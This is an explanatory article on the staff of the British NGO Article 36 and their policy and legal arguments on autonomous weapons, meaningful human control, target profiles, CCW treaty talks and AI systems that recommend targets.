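# The people of Article 36: Richard Moyes, Thomas Nash, Elizabeth Minor, Maya Brehm and their work on autonomous weapons

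## The founding of Article 36 and who has worked there

Article 36 is a small non-governmental organisation in the United Kingdom that tries to reduce the harm weapons do. Its staff draft policy, lobby diplomats and help to run international campaign coalitions. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded it in 2011, after working together on the campaign to ban cluster bombs. In September 2025, its staff page listed nine staff and consultants and a board of four. Its funders have included the governments of Norway, Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, the Holy See, the AI company DeepMind and an arms-control unit of the British government, whose policy on autonomous weapons Article 36 has tried to change.

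The organisation is named after Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, as it explained to job applicants on CharityJob. A state must determine whether international law would forbid the use of a weapon it is developing or buying. Nash thought most states did this badly and out of public view. In a 2015 interview, written up in Article 36's *'Virtually no public scrutiny'*, he contrasted the secrecy around new weapons with the checks on medicines and most consumer goods. He suggested that landmines and cluster munitions might never have come into use if states that took humanitarian concerns seriously had reviewed them first.

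*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Once a person switches such a weapon on, data from its sensors determine what it strikes, where and when. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Since 2017 the formal talks have taken place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

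The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants those talks to end in a treaty. Its members formed it in October 2012 and launched it in 2013, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*. In a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported having over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries. Article 36 was a founding member, and its staff introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the talks to describe the human judgement they want kept over each attack.

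### Thomas Nash

Nash came to campaigning through diplomacy. He graduated from Victoria University of Wellington in 2000 and went to Geneva as executive assistant to Clive Pearson, New Zealand's disarmament ambassador. There he helped prepare the 2001 conference that produced the UN's programme of action on small arms. He also got to know people from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines at meetings of the Mine Ban Treaty. The fullest account of these years is Scoop's *Cluster bomb campaign thanks Thomas Nash* (2011), a farewell notice from fellow campaigners in New Zealand.

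His next job is less certain. The European Leadership Network's *Thomas Nash* and openDemocracy's *Thomas Nash* both list the Canadian foreign ministry, as well as New Zealand's, among his employers. The farewell notice instead places him at Mine Action Canada in Ottawa, a member of the landmine campaign. Nash gave much the same account as the notice in Massey University's *Disarmament campaigner in social entrepreneur role* (2018), saying he worked for the government for a couple of years and then for the campaign's "Canadian wing". He may have done both jobs in Ottawa, but the only sources for the ministry post are two short author notes, which contributors usually supply themselves.

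In 2004 Nash became coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations against weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. He documented the effects of Israel's cluster munitions in Lebanon, including in the 2006 conflict. He also worked with Norway as it launched the Oslo Process, a series of conferences for states willing to write a new treaty. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. Massey University says he was coordinator until 2010, while the European Leadership Network says 2011. The dates differ because he announced his departure at a meeting in Laos in November 2010 and finished on 31 January 2011, according to the farewell notice.

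That notice, from the first days of February 2011, describes a new project on explosive weapons in towns and cities. Nash was to run it from the London office of the charity Action on Armed Violence, with support from that charity and Norwegian People's Aid. The notice does not mention Article 36, so the work seems to have begun slightly before the organisation. In a 2014 interview with UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, Nash explained why he and Moyes set up a separate body. He said they wanted to take up new subjects in disarmament and the protection of civilians, and could find no existing organisation that would leave them free to work on any weapons issue that needed attention. He also said that one of Article 36's main roles was running the International Network on Explosive Weapons. Article 36 worked on autonomous weapons from the start, as one of several subjects.

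In the interview, he also criticized the way states negotiate disarmament. He argued that nuclear-armed states dominate both the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the review meetings of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and have no common interest in moving forward. He doubted that reform could repair such bodies. He thought consensus was always good to have, but that "the consensus rule is too often abused by those who want a minimalist ...". He wanted states to be able to vote when talks deadlock or when a handful of governments try to weaken a text until it risks becoming meaningless. If that wasn't possible, he said, willing states should negotiate elsewhere, as they had over cluster munitions.

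Whether this is good advice depends on how much a treaty can achieve without the main military powers. In 2015 Nash wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons to go ahead with or without the states that had them. The UN adopted one in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters hope that if most states accept a rule, stigma will in time put pressure on those that reject it. Article 36 expresses the same idea more generally in its statement of values, where it stresses "the power and importance of social norms". Sceptics can fairly answer that a ban binds only the states that sign it, and that those states were the least likely to break it anyway.

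Nash did not at first apply this argument to the CCW. He told UNA-UK that its first meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, "went very well", that delegates had often referred to meaningful human control, and that he wanted experts to discuss further what the idea meant in practice. By the autumn of 2015 he was urging states to stop discussing and start negotiating a prohibition. He was more immediately worried about the next generation of drones, which armed forces might send out to pick targets and fire without a person involved, than about sophisticated artificial intelligence. By 2022 there was impatience with the forum itself. In an article that year titled *Killer Robots: Moving beyond the UN process*, Uldduz Sohrabi, then Article 36's communications adviser, blamed a few powerful states for blocking what the majority wanted.

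While he was director, Nash sat on the steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and in the leadership body of Stop Killer Robots. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The NZ Herald, reporting the prize, said Nash had left Article 36 in January of that year, before the UN negotiations on the nuclear treaty opened in March. His own claim in that article, "We helped plan the strategy", fits those dates. The article wrongly described Article 36 as the organisation that directs ICAN's efforts, when it was one of the groups on ICAN's steering body.

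Nash returned to New Zealand for the Green Party, and in June 2018 he became the first social entrepreneur-in-residence at Massey University's humanities college. He served on Greater Wellington Regional Council from 2019 (the starting year is from the Wikipedia article *2025 Wellington mayoral election*). He chaired its climate committee, according to his profile for The Conversation, and its transport committee, according to Newstalk ZB's *Thomas Nash* (2024). Wellington Regional Council's *Further Notice of Election and Poll and Declaration of Elected Candidates* (2025) does not list him as a candidate. He now works on cities, and Massey University's *NZ’s billion-dollar development opportunity to build our cities around public transport* (2026) introduces him as an adjunct lecturer who wrote a report on building around railway stations.

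### Richard Moyes and Laura Boillot

Moyes worked for years in mine clearance before moving into policy. The Org's *Richard Moyes*, a profile on a website that compiles company staff lists, lists him at the Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, from 1995 to 2004, first as an information officer and finally as programme manager for Sri Lanka. Article 36 adds that he set up and managed bomb-disposal projects there. From 2005 to 2010 he was director of policy at Landmine Action, which later became Action on Armed Violence. He also co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, where, according to openDemocracy's *Richard Moyes*, he led the negotiations on the definitions that determined which weapons the treaty would ban.

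The Org lists Moyes as starting at Article 36 in February 2011, the month after Nash left the coalition. No second source confirms the month, but it is consistent with the rest of the record. Moyes has worked there since, and also coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2024.

Richard Moyes's title varies between sources. ICRC's *Richard Moyes*, an author note for the Red Cross's law journal, lists him as managing partner, and openDemocracy lists him as head of policy. ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for arms control of robots, calls him managing director. Minor (2023), *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, a submission to the British Parliament by Elizabeth Minor, his colleague at the time, uses the same title. The staff page of September 2025 lists him as "a Director", and The Org gives him two of these titles at once. Most of the notes are undated, so they can't show whether the titles were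 a series of promotions, and nothing suggests that his work changed with them.

Laura Boillot is the other director. She worked on the Control Arms campaign and for the International Action Network on Small Arms, then became campaign manager and later director of the Cluster Munition Coalition. The Org's *Laura Boillot* lists her as programme manager at Article 36 from 2012 to 2023 and director after that. She coordinates the International Network on Explosive Weapons and handles much of Article 36's management. According to the staff page, she has contributed substantially to the work on autonomous weapons, but the page doesn't name a paper or a meeting.

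Nash, Moyes and Boillot all came from the same coalition, and Richard Lloyd, a board member, is a former director of Landmine Action. They had already seen campaigners and middle-sized states write a weapons treaty, which partly explains why Article 36 puts so much effort into coalitions and treaty texts.

### The advisers

Elizabeth Minor researched the recording of casualties at Oxford Research Group and at Every Casualty before she joined Article 36 as an adviser, according to Forum on the Arms Trade's *Elizabeth Minor*. None of her biographies gives a starting date, but she was there by about 2017, because Just Security's *Elizabeth Minor* describes her as an Article 36 adviser whose recent work was on the nuclear ban treaty's obligations to victims and the environment. She joined Stop Killer Robots as head of policy in August 2025, and Article 36's staff page did not list her a month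 later.

The sources give the fewest dates for Maya Brehm, a specialist in the law of war. Only me.sh's *Maya Brehm*, an automatically compiled profile that is weak evidence on its own, gives her title at Article 36, adviser and Geneva representative. ICRC's *Maya Brehm* and Just Security's *Maya Brehm* both describe her later post as a legal adviser at the ICRC, and the second places her in its Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit, but neither gives a year. The me.sh profile also lists a consultancy for the UN human rights office between her ICRC and Article 36 posts. If the list is in reverse chronological order, as such lists usually are, she worked for the UN office after Article 36 and before the ICRC.

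Sohrabi was a journalist before she became communications adviser. Rethinking Security's *Uldduz Sohrabi* lists her in that post in February 2022, and Kingston University's *Uldduz Sohrabi* describes her as combining it with research on autonomous weapons policy. Albane Guyot appears in a single document, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement of 27 March 2026 that she wrote with Moyes. Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI systems to recommend targets until there are rules for them. The statement does not give her job title.

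| Name | Role at Article 36 | Years there | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Nash | Co-founder and director | 2011 to January 2017 | Green Party; Massey University; Greater Wellington Regional Council |
| Richard Moyes | Co-founder; managing partner, managing director or director | 2011 onwards; still writing for it in March 2026 | None |
| Laura Boillot | Programme manager, then director | 2012 onwards; on the staff page in September 2025 | None known |
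| Elizabeth Minor | Adviser | No public start date (there by about 2017); left in 2025 | Head of policy, Stop Killer Robots, from August 2025 |
| Maya Brehm | Adviser and Geneva representative | No public dates | Legal adviser, ICRC |
| Uldduz Sohrabi | Communications adviser | There in February 2022; no public start or end date | None known |
| Albane Guyot | No public title | There in March 2026; no public start date | None known |

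### Dates and credit in the biographies

A staff page is poor evidence for dates. In September 2025, Katherine Young's entry on Article 36's page still described the 2022 launch of a research project as upcoming. A name on the page shows only that someone worked there when the entry was last edited, which may have been years before. A missing name is better evidence that someone didn't work there at the time, though not proof. Brehm, Sohrabi and Guyot were all missing in September 2025, but Guyot was writing for the organisation six months later. The newest equivalent, the July 2026 version of Article 36's *Who we are*, names the board but no staff, so it doesn't show who worked there in 2026. Dated documents, such as the 2011 farewell notice, Minor's evidence to Parliament and the March 2026 statement, are much better evidence.

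Most of the nine people on the 2025 page worked on explosive weapons, and only Moyes's entry lists autonomous weapons among current duties. Article 36 is well known for its part in the debate over autonomous weapons, but after Minor left it appears to have had one person working on the issue.

Claims of credit need more caution because the people who write them have a stake in them. Nash is described on openDemocracy as the Cluster Munition Coalition's "strategist", while Moyes is said to have "led strategy". In *What we do*, from July 2026, Article 36 claims to have "pioneered" the concept of meaningful human control, but on its earlier staff page it wrote that Moyes had "promoted" it as an organising term. Article 36 also writes on the 2026 page that "we" secured the nuclear treaty's provisions on victims and the environment, while according to Minor's biography at Stop Killer Robots, she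 pushed for them with colleagues. These accounts are compatible, but they leave unclear how much any one person did. Credit is also ambiguous in the March 2026 statement on AI targeting, which opens with Guyot's name before Moyes's but closes with the line "by Richard Moyes with Albane Guyot".

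## Richard Moyes's papers on autonomous weapons

### Who coined "meaningful human control"

Most of what Moyes has written on autonomous weapons develops the phrase "meaningful human control", and sources disagree about who coined it. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, an Article 36 background paper for a CCW meeting in April 2016, Moyes credited the organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017), a podcast from a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, credited him personally. His Article 36 staff biography credits him only with promoting the term. The organisation has the better claim, because Moyes could have taken the credit in 2016 and didn't. A podcast introduction is weak evidence, especially from an institute that had paid for some of his work on the idea.

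The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back at least to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. Article 36 released the paper for the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The printed version names no author. The web version, Boillot's *Killer Robots* (2013), appears under Laura Boillot's user name, which may show only who uploaded it. Others had already written about human control of weapons, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) credits Article 36 with moving it to the centre of the debate.

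In 2013 British ministers were promising that weapons would always remain under human control. The Ministry of Defence had been less firm in a 2011 doctrine note. It described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and waits for a person to approve the strike, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the system could properly assess the rules of war. Article 36 replied that a promise of "human control" meant little by itself, because a person sets some of the limits even for a fully autonomous weapon. It wanted operators to have enough information about the target and its surroundings, start each attack by a deliberate act, and answer for the result.

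The Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt thought existing law was sufficient and saw no need for a ban. Article 36 replied that if Britain believed the law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it could safely support a treaty that made this explicit. If it believed the law allowed them, its own promise not to build them was a reason to change the law. This argument is effective against a government that has made such a promise, but less so against one that thinks the law permits some uses and forbids others, and wants to judge them case by case.

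### The argument of 2016

By 2016 Moyes had built the phrase into an argument with two premises. First, people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Second, a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, with no understanding of the situation, isn't in control in any substantial sense. Article 36 (2015) had already put a rougher version of the second premise to British MPs. If both premises are right, people must keep more than formal control over the use of force, though the premises don't settle how much more.

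The rest of the argument is legal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places its duties on people. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, and Moyes took this to mean humans. A weapon that detects the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle and fires is only carrying out a process that a commander should have anticipated when deciding whether the attack was lawful. Moyes therefore disliked the common question of whether robots will be able to follow the law, because he thought it treated a machine as a legal agent.

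Those duties apply to each attack. A commander must aim at a specific military objective, weigh the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and be able to cancel the attack. Moyes concluded that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next, or set its own military objective, without a new human judgement. His conclusion rests on a reading of the law, not on what machines can do, so better AI does not refute it. An opponent has to dispute that reading, perhaps by arguing that a commander who sends out a well-tested system has already made the judgement the law requires.

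That dispute is hard to settle because the law doesn't say how large an attack can be. Moyes accepted that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. But if a weapon can search a wide area for a long time, a commander might call the whole search one attack and make one legal judgement about all of it. He worried that autonomy would stretch the term "attack" from single engagements to whole operations. An operation might then seem lawful because of its expected overall results, even though some of its strikes would have been illegal if judged separately.

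He gave the same answer to governments that rely on national weapon reviews. If a weapon changes what people accept as "an attack", it weakens the legal test that reviewers apply to it. In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), he added that each state reviews its own weapons, and that the law it must apply has no explicit rule on many of the new problems, such as a weapon that develops its own criteria for targets. Moyes still wanted states to carry out reviews, but with new rules to apply.

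Many critics objected that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states agreed what control people must have, and that the adjective was only a placeholder for that definition. He preferred "meaningful" because it was broad and didn't sound administrative or technical. He also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because states hadn't invented it.

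This is a good defence of the word, but it doesn't set a threshold. Amoroso and Tamburrini think "constructive ambiguity" helped the phrase spread, because states with different positions could all accept it. They also point out that even its supporters disagree about what it requires. Some of the confusion came from people shortening it. Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control *over individual attacks*, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that others were dropping the last three words. Without them, the phrase could refer to control over a weapon in general, which a state might claim to have simply because engineers had tested it.

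### The four elements and Heather Roff

Moyes's own attempt to fill in the content has four elements:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that the people who use it understand how it works.
- The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person should exercise judgement and act while that information is still current, and there should be a way to intervene in time.
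- People should be accountable to a certain standard, including those who make and maintain the weapon.

Moyes developed the elements with Heather Roff, a political scientist then at Arizona State University and Oxford. The Future of Life Institute gave Arizona State a grant for the work, and Article 36 was a partner. The elements appeared in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), written for the same CCW meeting as Moyes's own paper. Neither paper shows who contributed which element, so it is best to treat the list as joint work.

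In their joint paper, Roff and Moyes begin with what makes any technology controllable, then apply the answer to war. They wanted control at three stages: in design and training before a conflict, in each attack during it, and in systems of accountability afterwards. They held that a general's approval of a campaign is not enough, because someone must exercise control at the tactical level, where the attacks happen. They were more flexible about intervention, allowing that another system, instead of a person, might step in where a weapon acts faster than people can, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days.

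How much a commander can predict depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon, so the area and duration of the search matter. As an illustration that does not come from Moyes, suppose a weapon strikes anything with the heat signature of a vehicle. In one attack it searches 1 square kilometre for 10 minutes, and in another it searches 100 square kilometres for 24 hours. If a civilian starts a car in each square kilometre every ten minutes, the commander should expect one such car in the first attack and 14,400 in the second, because the second area is 100 times larger and the second period 144 times longer.

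In the first case, the commander could watch the whole area from a drone, count the vehicles and wait if a bus was approaching. What they saw before launch would probably still be true when the weapon stopped operating. In the second case, the commander might know where the villages are and how busy the roads usually get, but not which vehicles will be there the next morning. Families might flee along a road that was empty at launch. An enemy unit might surrender, or the commander might no longer want the attack. It is also hard to name the specific military objective of a search that large.

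The figure of 14,400 measures exposure and doesn't show how much control is lost. Moyes claimed only that a larger area and a longer time reduce control when the environments are equally complex, and he noted that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area of land. He didn't say where the limit should be between two such cases. He raised a similar problem about a group of fighting vehicles scattered over wider and wider ground, and concluded that the law alone doesn't show when a commander knows too little to judge.

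### From a principle to rules

In 2019 Moyes began drafting rules for a possible treaty. He outlined his approach to the Group of Governmental Experts in March, in a statement published as Article 36 (2019), and developed it that August in *Target profiles*. He started with a weapon's target profile, the set of conditions under which the weapon will apply force. Soldiers who fire an ordinary artillery shell choose where and when force will land, but with a weapon that has a target profile they choose what kind of thing it will hit, and its sensors determine the place and time. Moyes credited parts of this distinction to remarks Roff made in 2016.

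Such weapons are not new. In one of his examples, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150. People on foot should not set off the anti-vehicle mine, but researchers at Loughborough University, working for Landmine Action in 2001, found that a skipping child could exceed its threshold. A target profile only approximates what its designers want to hit. Civilian cars and military trucks both match a profile based on engine heat, and a commander who doesn't know this can't assess the danger to civilians.

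The idea also helped Moyes avoid an old argument about definitions. France and Germany wanted the CCW to discuss only fully autonomous weapons, which in their view didn't yet exist, and Germany described these as systems that act without pre-defined goals. Moyes put them inside a much broader category, as a type that states could ban. In 2024 the CCW's negotiators were working with a similarly broad description, which Article 36 welcomed in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024).

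He set out the full structure of a treaty in Article 36's November 2019 policy note, *Autonomy in weapons systems*. The treaty would cover every weapon that applies force based on sensor data, where no person has evaluated the data or set the time and place of the strike. It would ban those that target people, which Maya Brehm and Elizabeth Minor wrote about more fully, and those too complex for a commander to control. States could keep the rest under positive obligations. Users would have to understand what a weapon might hit by mistake, and limit the area it searches, how long it searches and how many times it can strike. For example, a navy could keep a gun that shoots down incoming missiles if its crew met those conditions.

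The ban on complex weapons is the harder of the two to apply. Moyes wanted it to cover profiles that change after activation without a commander's approval, because nobody can judge an attack in advance if the target profile might change later. He also included profiles built by machine learning, where commanders do not know which characteristics trigger a strike. That could rule out much of modern image recognition, since engineers often can't say which features of a picture a neural network responds to. In *Target profiles* he had accepted that a commander need not know the exact sensor values, only their practical consequences. But he argued that even thorough testing might miss some of those consequences with machine learning, because such systems can mistake an object for the target when a human would see no resemblance, and testers may not think to try that object.

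Moyes ends the November note by asking states that consider existing law adequate whether they would accept a weapon that picks out groups of people by perceived race, gender or age, or one whose users don't know what else it might attack. He suspected that these states were all confident in the law but did not agree on what it required. The questions are a fair test, because even a government that said its answer depends on the circumstances, as many answers in international humanitarian law do, would have to explain which circumstances matter.

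### The Guiding Principles, and whether machines could spare civilians

In November 2019 the CCW's members instead adopted eleven "Guiding Principles", and Moyes reviewed each one in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He thought most of them had little substance. The first affirms that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which no state had denied, and omits human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use weapons outside armed conflict. He valued the principle on human-machine interaction for tying that interaction to obeying the law, but only as a placeholder for later work. He wrote that the text closed on "a flat note of insecurity" with the last principle, which declares the CCW an appropriate framework for the issue.

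He also criticized fellow campaigners who still argued that autonomous weapons couldn't apply the rule on proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage expected. He thought this argument repeated the mistake of giving human duties to machines. He was unconvinced that autonomous weapons must leave an "accountability gap", with nobody answerable for what they do. He saw a danger that a commander could be formally accountable for a weapon with so much freedom that no one could reasonably hold the commander responsible for the outcome.

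In *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems*, Moyes (2019) blamed the CCW's consensus rule for the limited result, because a coherent structure required contested political choices. He wanted a large enough group of states and organisations to start using the same policy language without waiting for the others.

One of the principles encourages states to consider how the new technology could help in "upholding compliance" with the law. Moyes objected that people can always comply, because they can decide not to attack. He did accept that some new weapons may put civilians at less risk than the ones armies use now. Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise an earlier, more ambitious argument by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. He suggested that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they could hold fire more readily, aim more precisely and act without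 fear or anger, but he acknowledged that the technical problems were daunting.

When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer put this argument to Moyes in 2017, he replied that it depended on sorting people into "goodies" and "baddies", which nobody can do in a real conflict. He thought it dangerous to believe that machines could distribute violence to those who deserve it. He said that violence is a human problem and "needs to continue to be messy to some extent" if people are to recognise it as one. His point about sorting people is strong, because a more accurate weapon doesn't help if its data about who is a fighter are wrong. His point about messiness will not persuade anyone who judges weapons by how many civilians they kill, because if a machine did kill fewer, the families of those spared would have little reason to want a messier war.

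Moyes gives a better reply in *Target profiles*, where he considers a weapon that holds fire when it recognises an ambulance. Many vehicles serve as ambulances without clear markings, and the law already presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. A weapon that spares only what it recognises puts the burden on civilians to identify themselves. Commanders might also trust the safeguard enough to attack in places they would otherwise have avoided, which could increase total harm even if each strike became safer. Moyes still thought some safeguards of this kind might be useful, such as one that stops a ship's defences from firing when an aircraft crosses their path. He proposed that commanders assess the risk to civilians as though the weapon would not spare them, so that a safeguard could save lives without justifying extra attacks.

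### AI systems that recommend targets

In their statement of 27 March 2026, Guyot and Moyes discuss systems that fall outside the 2019 structure. Software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person still decides on each strike. But it raises the problem in the second premise of 2016, that the person may approve whatever the computer suggests. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a later academic framework, lists this tendency, known as automation bias, among the ways a person can lose control of a weapon while formally in charge of it.

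Guyot and Moyes want a halt until states agree on rules that prevent AI from being the main basis for life-and-death decisions. They would require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and the harm they cause, and to make the systems traceable. They also propose a right for individuals to keep their personal data out of such systems, which companies would have to protect. This proposal is new to Article 36's argument and moves part of the responsibility from commanders to the firms that hold the data. The statement doesn't explain how someone in a war zone could use the right against an enemy's army.

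The halt is in one respect stricter than what Moyes proposed for autonomous weapons in 2019. He would have let armies keep, under conditions, many weapons that strike vehicles or missiles without further human approval, whereas the 2026 statement asks states to suspend even AI recommendations that a person must approve. One reason for the difference may be how armies have used these systems. Guyot and Moyes wrote that the pattern so far was more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that imagined benefits to civilians should not outweigh harm that had already happened. The statement presents the 2019 worry that safeguards might encourage more attacks as fact, but gives no figures or cases to support it.

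They also urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW's Review Conference that November. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate. According to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open.

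## Maya Brehm's and Elizabeth Minor's research and writing

### Brehm on the law of war and human rights law

Maya Brehm gave human rights law a much larger place than Moyes did, who built his case on international humanitarian law. In *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm (2017) argued that humanitarian law is never the only law that applies to an autonomous weapon, and often isn't the main one. She wrote the study as a researcher at the Geneva Academy, a law institute that had Swiss government support for this work. She did not write it for Article 36, but Moyes commented on a draft.

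Humanitarian law allows what Brehm calls "categorical" targeting, in which soldiers in battle may attack enemy soldiers because they belong to the enemy's forces, whatever each of them is doing. Human rights law, which governs policing and continues to apply in war where humanitarian law doesn't displace it, requires a reason to use force against the particular person. A machine can apply a category more easily than it can judge an individual, so Brehm found some room for lawful use of autonomous weapons under humanitarian law and extremely little under human rights law.

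Brehm examined weapons that guard a boundary, such as the edge of a military camp. Suppose such a gun detects someone approaching at night. Its sensors might register the same movement whether the person is an enemy fighter on the attack or a thief. Humanitarian law governs the use of force against the fighter, but human rights law governs it against the thief, and the guards would have to consider a warning or an arrest before they fired.

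Brehm concluded that a person must determine in time which law applies, and adjust the operation if that changes. People must also stay close enough to the targeting process to explain why the algorithm selected a particular target. Outside the conduct of hostilities, she wanted someone personally engaged in every use of force, which leaves almost no place for autonomous weapons in police work. In battle she would accept less involvement, but commanders would have to limit each attack in area and time, and keep continuous or at least "frequent, periodic" control over it so that they could notice a change and respond.

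This is more exact than the four elements of 2016, since a commander who launches a weapon for a day and never checks on it clearly fails the test. The test still sets no minimum frequency for checks, and an hourly check that suits the open sea would be useless in a town. Brehm also had to extend existing law to reach these limits. She acknowledged that no international rule specifically restricted autonomy in weapons, and that courts had rarely dealt with automated killing.

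By November 2018 Brehm was representing Article 36, a date missing from her biographies. In a statement to CCW members, published as Article 36's *Science, technology and weaponisation* (2018), she warned that new devices could reproduce the effects of banned weapons without falling under the wording of the bans. She asked whether nanomaterials that are hard to find in human tissue, or to remove from it, comply with the CCW protocol banning weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect. She also asked how states, having banned lasers designed to blind, should regard devices that attack hearing. She gave autonomous weapons as an example of a different problem, a technology that makes people morally uneasy before they have identified why. She supported India and Switzerland's suggestion that states map the relevant science, but didn't propose a rule on autonomous weapons.

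### The case against weapons that target people

In *Targeting people*, a policy note of November 2019, Article 36 called for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, as part of the treaty structure that Moyes set out that month. A footnote on the first page names Brehm as the author.

She first set out whom the law protects. Attackers may target members of a state's armed forces and those members of an armed group whose continuing function is to fight. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters gain protection when they fall into enemy hands, when wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness leave them defenceless, or when they clearly show that they want to surrender. An attacker in doubt must presume that the person is protected.

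Sensors can detect a rifle, a posture or body heat, but not a person's legal status. Brehm thought that even a firearm combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location would not be enough to make someone a lawful target, because "direct participation" depends on circumstances that someone has to interpret. She compared the problem with "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorism but whose identities are unknown. People still take part in each of those strikes, yet critics object that the categories put civilian men of military age at greater risk. Surrender is especially hard to encode. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) quotes the view that recognising it from body language takes cultural understanding that biometric markers would miss.

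One way around the problem is to clear everybody out of an area and let the weapon treat anyone who enters as a target. Brehm objected that people in the zone would have to prove they were not targets. Moyes had made a similar objection to weapons that spare only the ambulances they recognise. Another way is to wait for better technology, such as the "Ethical Governor" that Ronald Arkin proposed. Brehm called such proposals "imaginary techno-fixes". She thought they mistook legal judgement for computation, and that states shouldn't base policy on technology that didn't exist yet.

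She also held that the practice would be wrong even if the weapon never picked the wrong person. Commanders may always choose to spare a lawful target, and she thought they give up that discretion when they fix the decision in code beforehand. They may also be unable to explain afterwards why the weapon killed a particular person, which the victims and any court would want to know. And nobody ever considers that person as a fellow human being of equal worth, because the weapon fires when it matches a pattern.

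One objection is that humanitarian law already lets soldiers kill enemy combatants as a class. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider the individuals in it either. If a target profile covered only armed people in an enemy trench, far from any town, and the commander limited the weapon to a few minutes, the attack might comply with the law. Brehm's 2017 study partly supports this objection. In it, she concluded that humanitarian law leaves room for autonomous weapons wherever it permits categorical targeting, and reported that some legal scholars considered a ban "misguided".

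She argues that even a narrow profile still has to recognise a soldier who drops his rifle or lies wounded. Moyes added a practical difficulty in the podcast *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021). The narrower a profile is, the more often the weapon will miss a real target that stands at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree. Armies don't want to waste an expensive missile because it failed to recognise a tank, so they have a reason to keep profiles broad. He was talking about vehicles, but soldiers change posture and take cover far more than tanks do.

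These replies are strong against most weapons an army might want to use around civilians. They are weaker in the case of the isolated trench, where anyone arguing from dignity has to explain why a shell is acceptable. Brehm could say that the gun crew at least chose that trench at that moment for a reason. But this supports tight limits on area and time, which she had already proposed in 2017, more than it supports a complete ban.

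The history of weapons law offers a better defence of the ban, because states have often prohibited the use of particular weapons against people. Brehm cited the bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Campaigners usually choose mines, as in Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022). The ICRC (2026) used the same example in March, noting that states tried restrictions before a full prohibition. Mines are a good precedent for the argument about mistakes, since states banned them for being indiscriminate. Blinding lasers are a better precedent for Brehm's moral argument, because that ban protects soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill and states adopted it before armies used the weapon widely.

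Brehm did not think a ban on targeting people would be enough. A German army paper of October 2019 suggested that states could limit a ban to weapons that target people, excluding those meant mainly for use against objects. She answered that people die inside vehicles and buildings too. She wrote that many of her objections also apply to weapons used against objects, though their use may be justifiable in limited circumstances that states had yet to define. Her distinction between people and objects therefore looks partly like a compromise, because the crew of a tank struck for its engine heat get no more individual consideration than a soldier targeted on foot.

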